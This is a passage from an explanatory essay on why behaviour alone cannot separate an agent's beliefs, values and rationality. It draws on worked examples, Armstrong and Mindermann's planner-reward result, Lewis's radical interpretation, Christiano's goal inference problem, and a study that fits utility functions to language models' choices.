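Suppose the council gives Uma padded clothing that halves the harm from a fall to 5. If her belief stayed at 10%, she would cross on 82% of mornings. But the padding alarms her, and she now thinks she has a 20% chance of falling. Her expected loss is 1 again, so she still crosses on 73% of mornings. An observer who looked only at her crossings would conclude that the padding made no difference to her. If the observer also asked her about the risk before and after, they would see that the padding halved the harm from each fall and doubled her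 estimate of the danger.

Survey answers can also be wrong. If Uma believes 10% but says 20%, perhaps because she prefers round fractions, the observer will infer a loss of 5 instead of 10. Paying people for accuracy may not help when they care about the event, as with the scoring rule for the paralysed man's wife. And a stated probability is not a choice, so someone who insists on the strict form of revealed preference can't use it. But the survey gives the observer a number that doesn't depend on the assumed loss. The observer can check that number against other evidence, such as whether Uma changes her route when she hears the true risk.

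### Utilities fitted to language models' answers

Researchers have begun to apply the same tools to language models. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, collects a model's choices across many scenarios and tests whether a single utility function explains them. It reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences. Coherence alone doesn't separate beliefs from values, though, since both Ann and Bea have perfectly coherent preferences.

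The paper also tests whether the fitted utilities obey expected utility, including for lotteries with unstated probabilities. Such lotteries could reveal a model's probabilities under certain conditions. Suppose a model's answers imply a utility of 0 for a charity receiving nothing, 10 for the charity receiving a million dollars, and 3 for a scenario in which a court will decide whether the charity inherits a million dollars. If the money has the same utility however the charity gets it, the implied probability that the charity wins is 3/10.

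But the model may instead assign a 50% chance to winning and a utility of only 6 to an inheritance won in court, which also yields 0.5 × 6 = 3. Knowing the utility of the million dollars outside this scenario doesn't rule this out, because the money's utility may be different in court.

Another problem is that a scenario's utility isn't enough to determine the probabilities of more than two outcomes. Suppose the parties could also settle, which would give the charity a smaller sum with a utility of 6. The scenario would have a utility of 3 if there were a 30% chance of winning and no chance of a settlement, but also if there were a 50% chance of a settlement and no chance of winning. The researcher would need more scenarios with the same court case but different known rewards for its outcomes, much as Reddy and colleagues used several tasks with the same controls.

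Lotteries with stated probabilities can help with the scale. If the model is indifferent between the original court case and a stated 30% chance of a million dollars, the researcher can infer that the model's probability is 30% without first deciding how answer frequencies translate into utilities. Iris's choices between bets and sure payoffs revealed her beliefs in the same way. The researcher must still assume that the model values the money equally whether it comes from the court case or the lottery, and that it treats a stated 30% as 30%.

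The researcher could also ask the model how likely the charity is to win. An answer of 30% would support the first explanation, and 50% the second. But the probability a model gives when asked may differ from the one that best explains its choices, so agreement between the two would be more convincing if it held across many scenarios.

Language models do make one kind of test easier. A researcher can ask a model to compare a million dollars from a court victory with a million dollars from an ordinary gift, and can ask each question in a fresh context so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. Nobody could offer Mr Smith the corresponding choice. If the model preferred the gift, that would be evidence against treating the two sums as equally valuable. But the questions are hypothetical, and a model that answers them consistently may choose differently when it can act on its choice.

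## When the agent's rationality is also unknown

An observer can infer Uma's beliefs from her walks only by assuming that she tends to choose what she thinks is better for her. Boltzmann choice lets her make mistakes but fixes how often she makes each one. Real people make systematic mistakes that don't follow this pattern. The observer may therefore have to infer how well Uma chooses, along with her beliefs and values.

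In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that behaviour alone can't determine an agent's beliefs, values and rationality all at once. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, so that π = p(R). The planner contains the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. Uma's belief that she has a 10% chance of falling is part of her planner, so the belief-value confound is a special case of the problem of separating planners from rewards.

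Suppose the observer knows the environment and everything the agent would do in it. For any policy π and any reward function, there is still a planner that turns that reward into π, namely one that produces π whatever the reward is.

Walt sets his alarm for six every night, then turns it off every morning and stays in bed. Most people would say that he wants to get up early but lacks willpower when he is half asleep. Call the planner and reward in this explanation p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann's results supply several others:

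- Walt cares about nothing, so his reward is always zero. His planner ignores rewards and simply produces what he does.
- Walt gets a reward of 1 for whatever he does in each state and 0 for anything else. His planner is greedy, meaning that it picks the action with the highest immediate reward. He sets alarms because he loves setting them, and turns them off because he loves turning them off.
- Walt gets a reward of −1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, and his planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.
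- Walt's reward is −R, so he wants to stay in bed. His planner is −p, which treats any reward as p would treat its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so he behaves exactly as before.

A second environment helped an observer identify Tess's rewards, but it wouldn't help here, because an agent with −p and −R behaves like one with p and R in every environment.

Anyone who wants to help Walt therefore has little information to act on. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, some possible reward function makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss. If the helper only has to decide whether to wake Walt, and rewards range from −1 to 1, the worst possible loss is 2. The helper can keep the expected loss to 1 by tossing a coin, and no strategy guarantees a lower one.

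### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the sensible explanation

When several explanations fit the data, we usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the explanation. They prove that the first three of Walt's alternative explanations have a complexity within a small constant c of that of the simplest explanation that fits.

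The argument starts with the simplest pair of planner and reward. A short program can recover the policy from this pair by applying the planner to the reward, and another can turn the policy into one of the three alternatives, for example by giving a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does. The alternative is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. The fourth explanation needs only two extra minus signs, so its complexity is within c of the sensible explanation's. The theorem requires a programming language in which none of these conversions adds more than c to the program's length.

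Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the simplest ones. A full account of someone's biases has to include how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation would only tie with the simplest ones, so simplicity still wouldn't favour it.

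One objection is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of Walt is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and note that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable language.

If the conjecture is right, the objection is weak against the Walt who cares about nothing. Suppose the sensible explanation is thousands of bits longer. A language that made the sensible explanation the shorter one would need a great deal of information about human psychology built into it, and the observer would have to get that information from somewhere.

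The objection is stronger for the explanation with the minus signs. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If the minus signs add ten bits, Walt is about a thousand times more likely to want to get up than to want to stay in bed, although the two explanations count as comparable under the theorem when c is ten. His behaviour can't change these odds, because both explanations predict it equally well. But a language built around minimising instead of maximising could favour the opposite conclusion just as strongly, so the observer's opinion of what Walt wants would depend on the choice of programming language.

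Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting the time a program takes to run doesn't rule out the planner that ignores rewards, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a planner could ignore rewards in some states and be greedy in others, which would let us divide the complexity between the planner and the reward in any proportion.

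### A diner who always orders the worst dish

Clara's ranking of menus and her orders together identified how likely and how strong each of her tastes was. But this result also assumes that she tries to get what she wants.

Zoe's utilities are the negative of Clara's. On three evenings out of four, she values salad 1 more than steak, and on the other evening she values steak 3 more than salad. She always orders what she likes least. The lottery that minimises −Uₛ on a menu also maximises Uₛ, so she orders exactly as Clara does, provided they break ties the same way.

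Zoe knows that she will do this. By her own utilities, a menu is worth

W(A) = Σₛ μ(s) · min{−Uₛ(p) : p in A} = −Σₛ μ(s) · max{Uₛ(p) : p in A} = −V(A),

where V(A) is the menu's value to Clara. Zoe also chooses menus by the inverted rule, so she picks A over B when W(A) is lower than W(B), which is exactly when V(A) is higher than V(B). For example, if we give the dish that Clara wants less a utility of zero each evening, a menu with both dishes is worth 1.5 to Clara and −1.5 to Zoe. A menu with only one dish is worth 0.75 to Clara and −0.75 to Zoe. Both of them book the restaurant with both dishes, Clara because it is the best for her and Zoe because it is the worst.

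Zoe satisfies all of Ahn and Sarver's axioms, because the axioms are about choices and she makes the same choices as Clara. Their uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to her because their definitions assume that the agent maximises, both when she values a menu and when she orders from it. Among agents who maximise, we can multiply utilities only by a positive number, and Zoe's utilities are Clara's multiplied by −1. Dropping salad from the menu would make Clara worse off by 0.75 and Zoe better off by 0.75.

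An observer who assumes that Zoe maximises will at least be right about how likely each of her tastes is. An observer who assumes the same of Yves will be wrong even about that, because Yves has no tastes. He chooses restaurants from a list that copies Clara's ranking, and uses a random number to order steak three times out of four. His choices are the same as Clara's and Zoe's, but they don't reflect any belief about what he will want.

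The observer's conclusions are right only if the agent maximises at both stages. Suppose Zoe still orders the worse dish but chooses restaurants sensibly. If she knows what she will order, she prefers a restaurant with only one dish, so the observer can tell her from Clara. But if she wrongly expects to order the better dish, adding salad to a steak-only menu is worth ¾ × 1 to her, and adding steak to a salad-only menu is worth ¼ × 3. Both are 0.75, as they are for Clara, so the two women rank every menu of these dishes and their mixtures the same way. Their rankings match because Clara's two products happen to be equal.

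### Whether desires require rationality

It may seem wrong to say that Zoe dislikes steak when she goes to so much trouble to get it. Several philosophers have argued that an agent can't have beliefs and desires unless they make reasonable sense of its behaviour. Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes and wants. Under Lewis's principle of rationalisation, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Under his principle of charity, Karl should believe and desire roughly what he ought to, given the life he has led. Donald Davidson's principle of charity also requires us to interpret people's words so that most of what they hold true is true. Daniel Dennett held that we attribute beliefs and desires to a physical system when we take the "intentional stance"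 towards it.

This is a good reply to the idea that everyone might be like Zoe. If the state we called "disliking steak" made everyone seek out steak, we would have no reason to call it a dislike.

But Lewis's theory allows for a few people like her. Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis required only approximate rationality, and that a state counts as a desire for steak because of what it normally does in creatures of that kind. In a few individuals, the state may rarely have its normal effects. Lewis (1983) wrote in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that he had first stated the problem too individualistically. On this view, Zoe dislikes steak if she is in the state that makes most people avoid it, but her choices can't show whether she is in that state.

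Requiring rationality doesn't rule out the Walt who loves turning off alarms either, since he always gets what he wants and so is more rational than the Walt who lacks willpower. Lewis dealt with such cases by adding what he called principles of humanity, which favour beliefs and desires we can make sense of. His example of a desire we couldn't make sense of is a basic craving for a saucer of mud. These principles exclude a basic love of turning off alarms, but only by limiting what Walt can value before the observer looks at what he does. Two observers who disagree about which desires are reasonable may interpret him differently.

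Charity about beliefs is also controversial. McGinn (1986) argues in *Radical interpretation and epistemology* that if Davidson were right, sceptical doubts about the external world wouldn't arise, which McGinn considers absurd.

The belief-value confound remains even if we assume that an agent is rational. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson examine a theorem that Davidson and Lewis both cited. The theorem derives probabilities and utilities from preferences in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, but they point out that it usually determines only the products of the two. For example, if a woman hopes for a successful career, her preferences may not show whether she thinks it more likely that she will succeed and it will snow in London, or that she will succeed and it will snow in Copenhagen.

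Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that Savage's stronger axioms don't help, because they require people to rank impossible acts and no ordinary person comes close to satisfying them. Elliott thinks critics have misunderstood the role of theorems like Savage's in Lewis's theory, but agrees that rationality alone leaves beliefs and desires badly underdetermined.

### Asking the agent, or looking inside

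The observer could ask Zoe whether she likes steak, but her answer is also a choice. If she always does what she wants least, she may also give the answer she least wants to give. So what people say is useful only if we assume that they usually tell the truth about what they want. This is weaker than assuming that they choose well. Walt may truthfully say that he wants to get up even though he turns off his alarm, and the observer can then conclude that turning it off is a mistake. But people's accounts of their own values are not fully reliable, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that these accounts can change with the order of the questions.

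How an agent reaches a decision can also provide evidence. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one possible pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same choice under both explanations, although her beliefs and values are reversed.

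If Alice were a computer program, we could look at her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. Her choices in other games, such as one where she had already seen Bob's cards, could also distinguish the two.

To read the code, we have to know what its variables stand for, and we can't always rely on their names. The problem is worse for Zoe. A program that gives each dish a number and picks the lowest works in almost the same way as one that reverses the sign and picks the highest, so we would need some other reason to call the number a utility instead of a disutility. If Zoe's brain showed the activity that accompanies disgust in other people whenever she ordered steak, that would be evidence that she dislikes it. But we would have to assume,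 as Lewis's theory does, that the activity means the same in her as in them.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that observing behaviour cannot establish. People must already share some of them, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

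A small assumption can sometimes be enough. If the observer knows that Zoe either always maximises or always minimises, and that she would hate to eat broken glass, her choice between glass and salad would show which she does. But this test wouldn't help with Walt, who could choose sensibly about glass and still make mistakes about alarms.

Other assumptions describe how people plan. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that people alternate between limited planning and acting. If someone takes a path that turns out to be blocked, they may have wanted something beyond the obstacle and not planned far enough ahead to notice it, so the observer doesn't have to conclude that they wanted to reach a dead end. If this account of how people plan is wrong, the inferred goal may be wrong too.

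Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that anyone can yet give such an account for human behaviour in general. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after seeing any possible sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes the difficulties of collecting and processing data, but he considers it wide open.

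He argues that predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, is the wrong test because a perfect model of a person would only reproduce that person's choices, including the mistakes. To make better choices on their behalf, the observer has to know which parts of their behaviour to discard, so the model of their errors is "the main affair". More data can't supply a model of errors, because a model that treats a choice as a mistake can predict it just as well as one that treats it as a preference.

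A perfect copy of Nadal, for example, would serve no better than he did. Anderson and colleagues could calculate a better strategy for him only because they assumed he wanted to win.

Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another. He doesn't expect them to work for designing a city or running a company. People are not rational agents with random noise added, and he thinks a model of how they fall short of their goals may be as hard to write as a complete model of their behaviour. Asking what the human brain is optimising doesn't solve the problem either, since the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what most people mean by their values. He thinks cognitive science might one day solve the problem, but is more likely to show that the question wasn't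 well defined.
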